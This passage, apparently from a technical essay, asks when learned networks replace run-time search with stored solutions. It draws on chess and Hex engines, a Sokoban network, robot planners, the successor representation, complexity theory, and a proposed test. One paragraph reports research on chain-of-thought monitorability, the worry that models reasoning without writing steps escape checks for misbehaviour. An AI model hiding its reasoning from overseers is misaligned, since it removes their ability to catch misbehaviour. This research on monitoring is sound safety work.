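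The trained network estimates the chance of winning for each of the legal moves, usually about 30, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. Ruoss and colleagues call this "searchless" because the program never examines the opponent's replies. It still compares moves at run time, which is the shallowest kind of search.

The table shows results from a tournament between engines and from 10,000 chess puzzles, where the program had to find the whole winning sequence. Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated 400 Elo above another should score about ten times as many points in games between them.

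| Player | Looks ahead | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2,025 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | no | 2,259 | 94.5 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2,299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1,992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2,470 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2,418 | 95.9 |
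| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2,858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2,711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2,935 | 100.0 |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are engines that learned by playing against themselves. They give the clearest measure of what search adds, because each engine uses the same networks with and without search. Search added 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. A better network can make up most of such a difference, since Leela's network without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search.

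The largest transformer finished 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it should score about 9 percent of the points in a match between them. Increasing the network from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, and then doubling its size added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would need about ten more to catch up. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that size alone will be enough and suggest that the network may need a different architecture. They report that ChessFormer, a transformer the Leela team designed for chess, outperforms their networks of similar size with less computation.

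Almost every game soon reaches a new position, so the network can't be looking up positions it has memorised. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Part of this approximation may be computation carried out across the layers. In their tests of small networks with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 55 percent with two layers to 81 percent with 16, but did not improve further with 32.

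The transformer had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 percent, however many moves it took. In one game, a small version had a checkmate in three moves available but began one that took five. Since the network has no record of its previous moves, it could switch to another winning plan on the next turn and never complete one. Storing the distance to checkmate would avoid this, because the distance falls with every correct move.

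Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had winning chances above 99 percent, so the transformer's rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess reflects a small amount of search. That rating is at grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. One likely reason is that people resign lost positions, while programs play on. Programs may also punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

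Replacing the search didn't make the program faster. Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as too slow for computer chess tournaments, where engines have limited computing time. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can replace much of the search for a fixed goal, but winning was the only goal involved, so the experiment didn't test whether the network could play for a different one.

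### The exchange rate in Hex

Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and search more systematically in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones used different amounts of computation to train AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones then varied how much tree search the networks used during play.

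Jones found that, at a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the search needed by a factor of about 15. At that rate, if an agent needs to examine 3,375 positions per move to play at a certain level, ten times the training computation would reduce that to about 225 positions, a hundred times to about 15, and a thousand times to about one.

| Training computation | Positions examined per move |
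|---|---|
| 1× | 3,375 |
| 10× | 225 |
| 100× | 15 |
| 1,000× | 1 |

With one position, the network plays its first choice and there is no search left to replace.

Whether extra training saves computation overall depends on how many moves the agent plays. Suppose the original training used as much computation as searching for a billion moves. Training ten times as much adds the computation of searching for another nine billion moves, but cuts the search on each move by fourteen-fifteenths. The computation saved exceeds the computation added after about 9.6 billion moves.

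Much of the training computation is search, because an AlphaZero-style network learns to predict the results of its own tree searches. The chess transformers likewise learned from Stockfish's searches, so in both games much of the search was done before play instead of during it.

### A search procedure stored in the weights

A network can also store a method of searching and run it on each new problem. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed the clearest example, a recurrent network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban without a built-in planner. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

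The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold the plan. For example, a high number for a square in one of these channels means that the player will push a box on that square to the right.

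The network builds a path with plan-extension kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. If the plan includes pushing a box right from one square, a kernel adds the same push from the next. The kernels that add a turn have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it.

The same kernels also carry back the negative signals that erase the end of a blocked path. If a box still has two possible routes, their directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and the stronger one remains. The path channels don't record route length, but the network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

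To check that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information those channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. The difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the success rate by 41.3 percent.

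Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found plans in a network of the same design. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to predict the direction in which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square. The probes did much better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

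A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They designed levels where the player could take a short or a long route, then altered the network's internal state to favour the long one. When they altered the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of trials, compared with 27.8 percent with random changes of a similar size. In levels where a box could take a short or a long route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

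Bush and colleagues also gave the network extra time by making the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, which added 15 passes through the network's layers. With these extra passes, the decoded plans better predicted what the player went on to do. During training, extra time began to help the network solve more levels only once the probes could decode its plans well. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an earlier result in which showing a network of this kind the first image ten times raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. The gain is modest because the network already plans during its ordinary passes.

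The rules stored in the weights contain some knowledge of how each move changes the board. When the network uses these rules to assemble a path, it evaluates alternatives and discards some, so it is searching at run time, even though no programmer wrote the search.

This helps explain how the network can handle new arrangements of walls and boxes, which a store of finished routes could not do. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 by 40 level after training only on 10 by 10 boards. The rules still worked on the larger board, but the trained strengths suited shorter paths, so the researchers had to multiply the strength of the plan-extension kernels by 1.4 to keep longer paths stable.

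The network comes closer to the five-step argument than the chess transformers do, because its plans change with the positions of the targets. But it reuses something much smaller than a solution to a subproblem. It extends paths a few squares at a time from both ends and joins them where they meet, without a stored route to a common intermediate state.

### Robots that plan without searching

Robot planners often search with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) tries to replace this kind of search. It starts with LeWorldModel, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change.

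LeWorldModel normally plans with the cross-entropy method. The planner tries 300 random action sequences, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal, and generates 300 more like them, for 30 rounds in total. With five predicted steps per sequence, each plan takes 45,000 predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced all of this with a small network that takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps remaining, and outputs the next action. They trained it on the recordings LeWorldModel learned from. For each training example, they picked two states up to 50 steps apart and taught the network to reproduce the action taken at the first. Training took about 20 minutes per environment. The table shows success rates from tests with 200 episodes.

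| Task | Learned planner (%) | Cross-entropy search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 98.7 | 67.0 |
| Reaching a target with a jointed arm | 99.7 | 70.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues also ran tests with 50 episodes, for eight comparisons in total. The learned planner matched or beat the search in all but block-pushing with 50 episodes, where it succeeded 84.7 percent of the time and the search succeeded 89.3 percent. The learned planner used 100 to 130 times less computing time per decision on average. Whole episodes ran only about 40 times faster for the two rooms and 8 or 9 times faster for the jointed arm, because the simulation also takes time.

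A learned planner can beat the search it replaces because the search relies on predictions that may be wrong and on a measure of distance to the goal that may be misleading. The comparison also favours the learned planner because it looks at a new image before every action, while the search commits to 25 actions at a time. Some of the learned planner's advantage may therefore come from reacting to what happens rather than from better plans. The goals were also close, since the robot had at most 50 steps to reach them.

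An earlier attempt by the same researchers shows that joining single steps into a plan requires a good way to choose the intermediate states. They trained a network to work out which action leads from one state to the next, which it did almost perfectly. To plan, they drew a straight line between the compressed descriptions of the start and the goal, and used the network to find the actions that would follow it. This worked poorly because points on the line needn't correspond to states that the robot can pass through.

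### When choosing among actions helps

Many robots now use large policies trained on recorded demonstrations. Such a policy can generate several actions at run time, and a second model can pick one. Two studies from 2026 differ on whether this is worthwhile.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, studied Cosmos Policy, which generates actions along with predictions of what the robot will see and how well it will do. They saved 263 states from simulated kitchen tasks and had the policy propose eight candidate action sequences for each. Twice for every candidate, they returned to the saved state, carried out the first 16 steps and let the same policy finish the task.

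Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value lowered the success rate by 1.66 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Most of the loss came from one task, turning on a stove, but excluding that task didn't produce a gain. Even choosing with the outcomes known in advance improved on random choice by only 1.40 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.25 to 3.40. In 82 percent of the states, all eight candidates had the same outcome, so the choice made no difference.

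A policy's average success rate isn't enough to tell whether choosing among several candidates could help. Suppose a policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time produces eight candidates. If each has an independent 60 percent chance of working, at least one will work 99.9 percent of the time, and a perfect selector could find it. If instead all eight work in 60 percent of states and none work in the rest, even a perfect selector will succeed only 60 percent of the time.

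Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, did find a benefit. They used a world model called WEAVER to predict the outcomes of several candidate actions from the robot policy π0.5, then had the robot carry out the most promising one. This raised the success rate by 14 percent on five real tasks, such as stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans.

The two studies differ in robots, tasks and models, so no single factor explains their different results. But WEAVER had at least one advantage. Good candidates were available because Jain and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which π0.5 succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. WEAVER's predictions were also accurate enough for choosing among the candidates to help, with a correlation of 0.87 between predicted outcomes and real success rates. The value estimates in Cosmos Policy didn't help even in the states where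 outcomes varied.

Jain and colleagues also used WEAVER to move the search into training. They had π0.5 try several courses of action from the same starting point inside the world model, then trained it to imitate the best one if it was clearly better than usual. This raised the real-world success rate by 38 percent, more than choosing among candidates at run time did. The difference doesn't come only from the timing of the search, because the imagined trials in training looked several action sequences ahead, while the run-time search looked only one ahead. Still, training let the robot benefit from the search without repeating it for every action.

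The best amount of search also varies from moment to moment. In *Pac-Man*, the ghosts keep moving while the program searches, so a good move can arrive too late. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to set how long an AlphaZero-style planner searches before each decision. During the search, the planner's policy network controls the game character and produces each move in about two milliseconds.

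In *Pac-Man*, Tetris and a timed version of Hex, more search improved play when the delay didn't count. When it did count, the network that chose the search time did better than any fixed amount of search in these games, *Snake* and timed Go. Stored responses were good enough for some decisions, but search improved others enough to justify the delay. The small network could often use the current state of the game to identify which decisions justified more search.

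### Unwritten reasoning in language models

Language models show a similar trade-off between stored knowledge and run-time reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The larger model needs fewer written steps, either because it has stored more knowledge or because it does more computation before writing each word.

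OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason when they can't write out any steps. Models improved at this during pretraining, when they learn to predict large amounts of text, as their perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict) fell. Some changes to the architecture also helped. OpenAI studied the question because its researchers check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, and they can't check steps that a model never writes. On LessWrong, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to reason without writing.

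A model with lower perplexity probably stores more facts and more solutions to common subproblems, so it can look up more answers. It may also have learned better methods for combining what it has stored inside its layers, as small transformers do when they merge sets of reachable nodes. The correlation with perplexity can't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI's reported change in architecture suggests that at least part of the improvement comes from hidden computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the change lets models compute for longer before producing each token of written reasoning. draganover cites a press report that one of the company's models, GPT-6 Astra, is a looped transformer. Looping adds computation without adding weights to store more knowledge. It can also make stored facts easier to combine, as it did in Zhang and colleagues'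 experiments with two-step questions, so the extra computation may consist partly of combining recalled facts.

Written steps don't settle the question either, because they aren't always the steps that produced the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often solved grade-school mathematics problems correctly while writing invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Such a model might have remembered a similar problem or worked out the answer internally. Problems that use invented facts given in the prompt would better distinguish these two explanations. The model couldn't have stored the answers, so if it reliably solved the problems without writing any steps, it would have to be computing the answers in its layers.

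## Where stored solutions stop being enough

A planner can fail even if every solution in its store was correct when it was saved. Two solutions can undo each other's work, and a solution can go out of date. For some kinds of problem, no store of reasonable size covers every case. Some situations are too new for the planner to have stored anything for them.

### Subgoals that undo each other

The joining rule combines a route from *s* to *w* with a route from *w* to *g*, where *w* is a complete state. Planners often split a goal into parts instead and solve each separately. The classic example of this method failing is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, whose planning program HACKER had trouble with it in the early 1970s.

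The problem has three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner moves one block at a time, and it can't move a block that has another on top.

Suppose the planner has stored the shortest solution to each half of the goal. To get A on B, it moves C to the table and then puts A on B. To get B on C, it makes the single move of putting B on C. Both solutions are correct, but the first leaves B stuck under A, and the second leaves A under two blocks. A planner that keeps looking up the shortest solution to whichever half is currently false finishes the tower but wastes moves.

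| Approach | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start with A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Start with B on C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Best plan | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

Subgoals are serialisable if they have an order in which the planner can always achieve the next one without undoing an earlier one. The two halves of this goal, A on B and B on C, are not serialisable. They become serialisable if the planner adds the subgoal of getting C onto the table. It can then get C onto the table, B onto C, and A onto B, in that order, without undoing a subgoal, whatever the starting arrangement.

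A similar rule works for any number of blocks. A block is in place if it and everything beneath it already match the goal. The planner moves every block that isn't in place to the table, then builds the towers from the bottom up. Any plan has to move each of those blocks at least once, and this rule moves them at most twice, so its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest possible plan. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly.

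A planner can therefore use stored solutions even when subgoals interact, if those solutions preserve the subgoals already achieved, though the resulting plans are longer. Korf's macros work this way for serially decomposable puzzles.

The alternative is to store a solution for every complete arrangement, which keeps the plans short but makes the store larger. A single goal then needs 13 stored solutions for three blocks and 58,941,091 for ten. Treating "Portland with a full tank" and "Portland with an empty tank" as different states is the same remedy, and it also makes the store larger.

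### A map of future visits

Stored solutions also depend on the world staying the same. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* (Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo, 2019) gives the example of a tourist who has worked out the best way into a city. On later visits, the tourist can reuse the route without thinking, unless a metro station has closed.

Some changes do less damage than others, depending on what the planner has stored. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed storing how often an agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with less weight on later visits. This is the successor representation. Let *T*(*s*, *s′*) be the probability that an agent in state *s* moves to *s′* next if it behaves as usual, and let γ be a number slightly below 1. The successor representation is the matrix

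*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + … = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹

where the identity matrix *I* counts the state the agent starts in, γ*T* counts the states one step away, and so on. If *R*(*s′*) is the reward in state *s′*, the value of being in state *s* is

*V*(*s*) = sum over *s′* of *M*(*s*, *s′*) × *R*(*s′*)

The agent therefore needs only one round of multiplication and addition at run time, however far away the rewards are.

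Suppose a maze has two one-way corridors from the entrance to the final room, room 6. The left corridor passes through rooms 1 and 2, and the right one through rooms 3, 4 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the entry *M*(1, 6) is 0.9² = 0.81 and *M*(3, 6) is 0.9³ = 0.729. If room 6 contains 100 points, the agent values the left corridor at 81 and the right one at 72.9.

| Situation | Value of left | Value of right | Agent goes | Agent should go |
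|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points in room 6 | 81 | 72.9 | left | left |
| 20 more points appear in room 4 | 81 | 90.9 | right | right |
| No extra points, but the door from room 2 to room 6 closes | 81 | 72.9 | left | right |

When the extra points appear, the agent only has to update *R*. It switches to the right corridor immediately, even if it found the points by being placed in room 4 and has never walked to them from the entrance.

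After the door closes, an agent placed in room 2 learns that it can no longer reach room 6 from there, so *M*(2, 6) falls to zero. But the agent updates a room's entries only when it leaves that room, so *M*(1, 6) is still 0.81. The next time the agent starts from the entrance, it walks into the dead end.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated changes in rewards and barriers in larger mazes based on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. An agent using the basic successor representation passed the reward test but failed the barrier test, whatever its settings. An agent that stored only single steps and worked out the consequences at run time passed both.

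In the example maze, *M*(*s*, *g*) equals γ raised to the distance from *s* to *g*. Goal-reaching networks learn this score, so closing a door makes their scores wrong in the same way, for every pair of states whose best route went through that door.

Another weakness of the successor representation is that *T* depends on the agent's usual choices. Suppose a side room off room 4 has always been empty. The agent has learned not to go in, so *M* contains almost no expected visits to it. If 1,000 points appear there, they hardly affect the value the agent gives to the right corridor, even though the agent could easily enter the side room once it reached room 4. Researchers call this test policy revaluation, because the agent has to change its policy at a later state to see why it should change its first move.

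### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people show the same pattern. In the first experiment, 58 people learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the last two images of each sequence. In some games the rewards had swapped places, and in others the links between the second and third images had swapped. Either change made the other starting image the better one.

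People revised their preference for a starting image more after the rewards changed than after the links changed. After the links changed, they still revised it more than when nothing had changed, but they took longer to answer. A second experiment, in which people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, gave a similar result, and people found policy revaluation about as hard as a change of links. Momennejad and colleagues could explain these results by a mixture of a stored successor representation and some computation from single steps.

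Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, repeated the comparison with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. The task took place in either a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. Participants learned the best of four paths, then experienced changes in the later part of the environment without returning to the start. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment often switched to the new best path after a reward changed, but after the links changed, they switched no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake.

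The same people did as well at policy revaluation as with ordinary changes in reward, which doesn't fit the standard successor representation. Musial and colleagues suggest that these people may have stored a map that treats every path as equally likely, perhaps because the task made them try each path once at the beginning. Such a map includes places that people later learn to avoid.

Another possibility is that people knew the single steps and planned from them, but learned about new links more slowly than about new rewards. Musial and colleagues think this less likely, partly because their models of a stored map fitted the choices somewhat better. Response times also suggest that people were not planning afresh, which should have taken longer. Across all participants, choices took an average of 552 milliseconds after a change of links, compared with 599 after a change of reward. In the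 earlier experiment, however, choices were slower after a change of links. Both studies show that people find changed routes harder than changed rewards, but what they store remains uncertain.

### Repairing an outdated store

Neural networks that learn a successor representation also have trouble when routes change. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) studies one such design, the forward–backward representation. It can produce a policy for a new goal without retraining, but it blends all the environments in its training data. If a position has a wall beside it in one maze and an opening in another, the network learns an average of the two, which may suit neither.

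Their remedy is a transformer that infers a description of the current maze's layout from a short recording of random movement in it. The main network takes this description as an extra input. A refined version also keeps the policies for different layouts further apart inside the network. The table shows average scores for moving a point through 30 mazes seen in training and 20 new ones.

| What the network receives about the maze | Familiar mazes | New mazes |
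|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A label that identifies the maze | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| An inferred description | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| An inferred description, with policies kept apart | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The label works like a key to a table, so it is excellent for mazes in the store and useless for others. The inferred description also works in new mazes, although the score still drops by more than a third, and the agent has to explore first at run time. Performance was poor when the recording was shorter than one full episode of 100 steps.

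The best answer to the problem of outdated entries comes from Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*. They point out that a new barrier changes only a few single steps, so the planner can correct its stored map instead of rebuilding it. In the maze with two corridors, the correction for the closed door is

new *M*(*s*, *g*) = *M*(*s*, *g*) − *M*(*s*, 2) × γ × *M*(6, *g*)

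The subtracted part is the score for going from *s* to room 2, through the door and on to *g*. It multiplies scores as the joining rule does, but to remove a route instead of adding one. For the trip from room 1 to room 6, the result is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the agent avoids the left corridor. For room 3, *M*(3, 2) is zero, so the score stays the same. The formula is this simple because the corridors are one-way. In general, the size of the correction depends on how many states have changed exits, so correcting for one closed door takes little computation even in a large maze.

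This correction isn't enough for an ordinary successor representation, because the rest of *M* is still based on the agent's old choices. If the agent used to leave the right corridor at room 4, the corrected map still predicts that it will, even when going straight on is now the only way to room 6.

Piray and Daw therefore store a different map, which assumes fixed default behaviour such as moving at random, and penalise the agent slightly for departing from the default. This penalty lets the planner calculate good choices for any new goal directly from the map, without working through the possible sequences of choices. In a maze of 100 squares, one stored map was enough to find the shortest path between every pair of squares.

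The method works less well when actions have random results. In one example, it ranks an even chance of winning or losing 10 points above a better alternative, because it calculates as if the agent could choose to win. Transitive RL has the same luckiest-route error.

The agent must also notice the change to make a correction. The agent that Maisto and colleagues describe goes back to full planning when it recognises that its circumstances have changed. Otherwise, it keeps repeating the old plan.

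### Problems with no small store

In classical planning, a state is a list of facts that are each true or false, and an action has preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. With 300 facts, there are more possible states than atoms in the observable universe. Tom Bylander showed in the early 1990s that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time.

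Planning is hard partly because plans can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs takes more than 18 quintillion moves. If the planner considers only plans of polynomial length, the problem becomes NP-complete. A program can then check a proposed plan quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Unlimited training probably doesn't remove this limit. A trained network performs a fixed set of operations on its input, so it is a kind of circuit. Its weights act as what complexity theorists call advice, extra information that depends on the size of the problem but not on the particular problem. Advice can take any amount of time to prepare.

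In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a series of classes of problems built on NP. Each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every", as in "there is a move such that for every reply there is another move". If it collapsed, the levels above the second would add no new problems. The theorem also covers networks that write out their reasoning, if the number of steps is polynomial, because all the passes through the network together still form a polynomial-size circuit.

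The PSPACE-completeness of planning and the Karp–Lipton theorem are proven. It is an assumption that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, although *Compilability of Abduction* describes it as widely believed. The faster algorithm for all-pairs shortest paths found in 2026 doesn't affect this assumption, because that problem already had a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Preparing for a known set of actions

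A planner often has a description of the available actions long before it receives a start and a goal. It could analyze the actions for any length of time and store whatever would help later. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) explains that theorists formalize this by specifying which part of the problem can be processed in advance and requiring the stored result to have polynomial size. Without a size limit, the planner could store the answer to every possible question.

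Marco Cadoli and colleagues developed complexity classes for problems of this kind. *Compilability of Abduction* uses them to study the search for explanations when general knowledge is available in advance and the observations arrive at run time. It notes that these classes are all different if and only if the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different.

Liberatore (1997), in *Compilability of Domain Descriptions in the Language A*, studied a formal language for describing the effects of actions, where the description of the domain stays fixed while the questions about it vary. He proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no general method can turn every such description into a polynomial-size data structure from which each question can be answered in polynomial time.

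The logic puzzle 3-SAT shows why knowing the actions may not help. Each condition in the puzzle involves three variables and rules out one of their eight combinations of true and false. With ten variables, there are 960 possible conditions, and a puzzle is any selection from them. The same set of actions can handle every one of these puzzles:

- One type of action sets a variable to true or false, and the planner can use it only once per variable.
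- Another type marks a condition as met, and the planner can use it only if the variables it has set satisfy that condition.

The goal is to mark all 960 conditions. The start state already marks the conditions that aren't part of the puzzle, so the planner only has to mark the rest. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The actions and the goal are the same for every puzzle, and only the start state differs. If studying the actions in advance made all later planning fast, the stored result would be advice for solving every 3-SAT puzzle of that size. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, the Karp–Lipton theorem would apply.

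Preparation can also change the language in which a problem is written. In *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011), Bernhard Nebel examines when a program can translate one planning language into another. The program translates the actions in advance, with no time limit, but the result must be of polynomial size. It must then translate each new start and goal quickly. Some languages allow conditional effects, where the result of an action depends on the current state. Nebel proved that a translation can remove these effects, but only if plan length may grow faster than in proportion to the original. Simplifying the actions can therefore make the plans considerably longer.

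Wentworth noted that solving every problem would be NP-hard, so he asked only for a method that solves a broad range of problems, ideally in a realistic environment. This narrower goal can be much easier to meet. In Blocksworld, a simple rule solves any problem with at most twice the necessary moves, and road maps have hubs that many routes pass through. The worst-case results rule out a small store that works for every set of actions, but they don't show that the problems people care about are among the hard ones.

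Any search that has to finish in polynomial time fails on the same worst cases, so they aren't a reason to prefer search over storage in general. The advantage of search is that it can run for longer when a problem turns out to be hard, which a network with a fixed amount of computation can't do.

### Situations that nobody could have stored

Thane Ruthenis raised a different argument for search in the comments on Wentworth's post. Agents in the real world often face circumstances unlike any they have met before, so they cannot have memorised the right response or even one close to it. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a new solution survive. Ruthenis expected the pressure to search to be even stronger on agents that must cope with entirely new environments, and suspected that human intelligence arose this way. Machine learning applies some of the same pressure, since developers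 often train models without repeating examples. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this point and called it "very good and important".

A new situation can still consist of familiar parts. Suppose a driver knows the best route between every pair of 20 cities, which makes 380 routes, counting each direction separately. By joining three routes at a time, the driver can plan 116,280 different trips that visit four of the cities in order, and may never have made most of them. STRIPS solved its fifth problem in the same way, by joining plans from earlier problems. The same parts can also recur many times in the examples given to a model, even if no whole example is repeated.

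A system can still fail at a new task when it has already learned the parts. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested a box-moving agent that failed even though it had practised both halves of its task. Language models can similarly fail to combine two facts that they can state separately.

The reply works less well for Ruthenis's case of an entirely new environment, because the parts may also be new. A driver who moves to another country can't use any of the 380 routes. More general knowledge still helps, such as how to read a map or that motorways tend to be faster. The Sokoban network's rules for extending a path are general in the same way. But the smaller the stored parts are, the more work it takes to assemble a plan from them. If the store contains only the single moves possible in each state, the planner has to assemble the whole plan at run time, which is ordinary search.

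The argument from novelty is therefore stronger when the individual steps are unfamiliar than when only their combination is new. It is also about what training should favour, so it doesn't show that any particular network searches.

### A test for recall and search

Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on Wentworth's post, wanted tests that could distinguish an agent that generates new heuristics from one that keeps reusing a few. A similar test could distinguish a network that joins stored solutions from one that searches. It needs three changes to the usual way of measuring performance on new goals. A randomly connected graph is a good place to try these changes because its layout gives few clues about which nodes lead where.

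The researchers train the network on many paths but hold out certain pairs of start and goal. No training path covers the whole trip between a held-out pair, but two or more training paths cover it in pieces. Each piece should also appear in training as part of other combinations, because a network may be unable to combine a fact that it has only used alone. A network that succeeds on the held-out pairs can't be looking up whole routes, but it could be either joining stored pieces or searching edge by edge.

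The researchers change one transition by telling the network, without retraining it, that a particular edge has closed. They first ask about that edge directly to check that the network has registered the change. This check addresses an alternative explanation that Musial and colleagues considered, that people were slow to learn about new links. The researchers then ask for trips that used to cross the edge but can still be made by another route. A network that relies on stored pieces will tend to send the traveller to the closed edge, as the successor representation does. Trips that never used the edge serve as a control.

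A network could pass this part by correcting its store, much as Piray and Daw propose, instead of searching.

The researchers vary the run-time computation by allowing the network more written steps or more passes through its layers. Better performance with more computation doesn't by itself prove that the network is searching, since joining five stored pieces takes more computation than joining two. They therefore keep the number of pieces the same and add promising dead ends. If the network can join the right pieces without searching for them, the extra dead ends should make little difference. If it searches, it should need more computation as the number of dead ends grows.

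| Method | New combination of known pieces | Route with a newly closed edge | Main use of extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up whole routes | fails | fails | none |
| Joining stored pieces | succeeds | fails | joining more pieces |
| Joining pieces after correcting the store | succeeds | succeeds if the store covers the detour | making corrections and joining more pieces |
| Searching edge by edge | succeeds | succeeds | exploring more wrong turns |

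These predictions assume that a network uses only one method, but a real network may use several. For example, it might recall most of a route and search only around the closed edge. Varying the length of the detour would help detect this combination, because such a network would need more computation for longer detours but not for longer stretches of familiar road.
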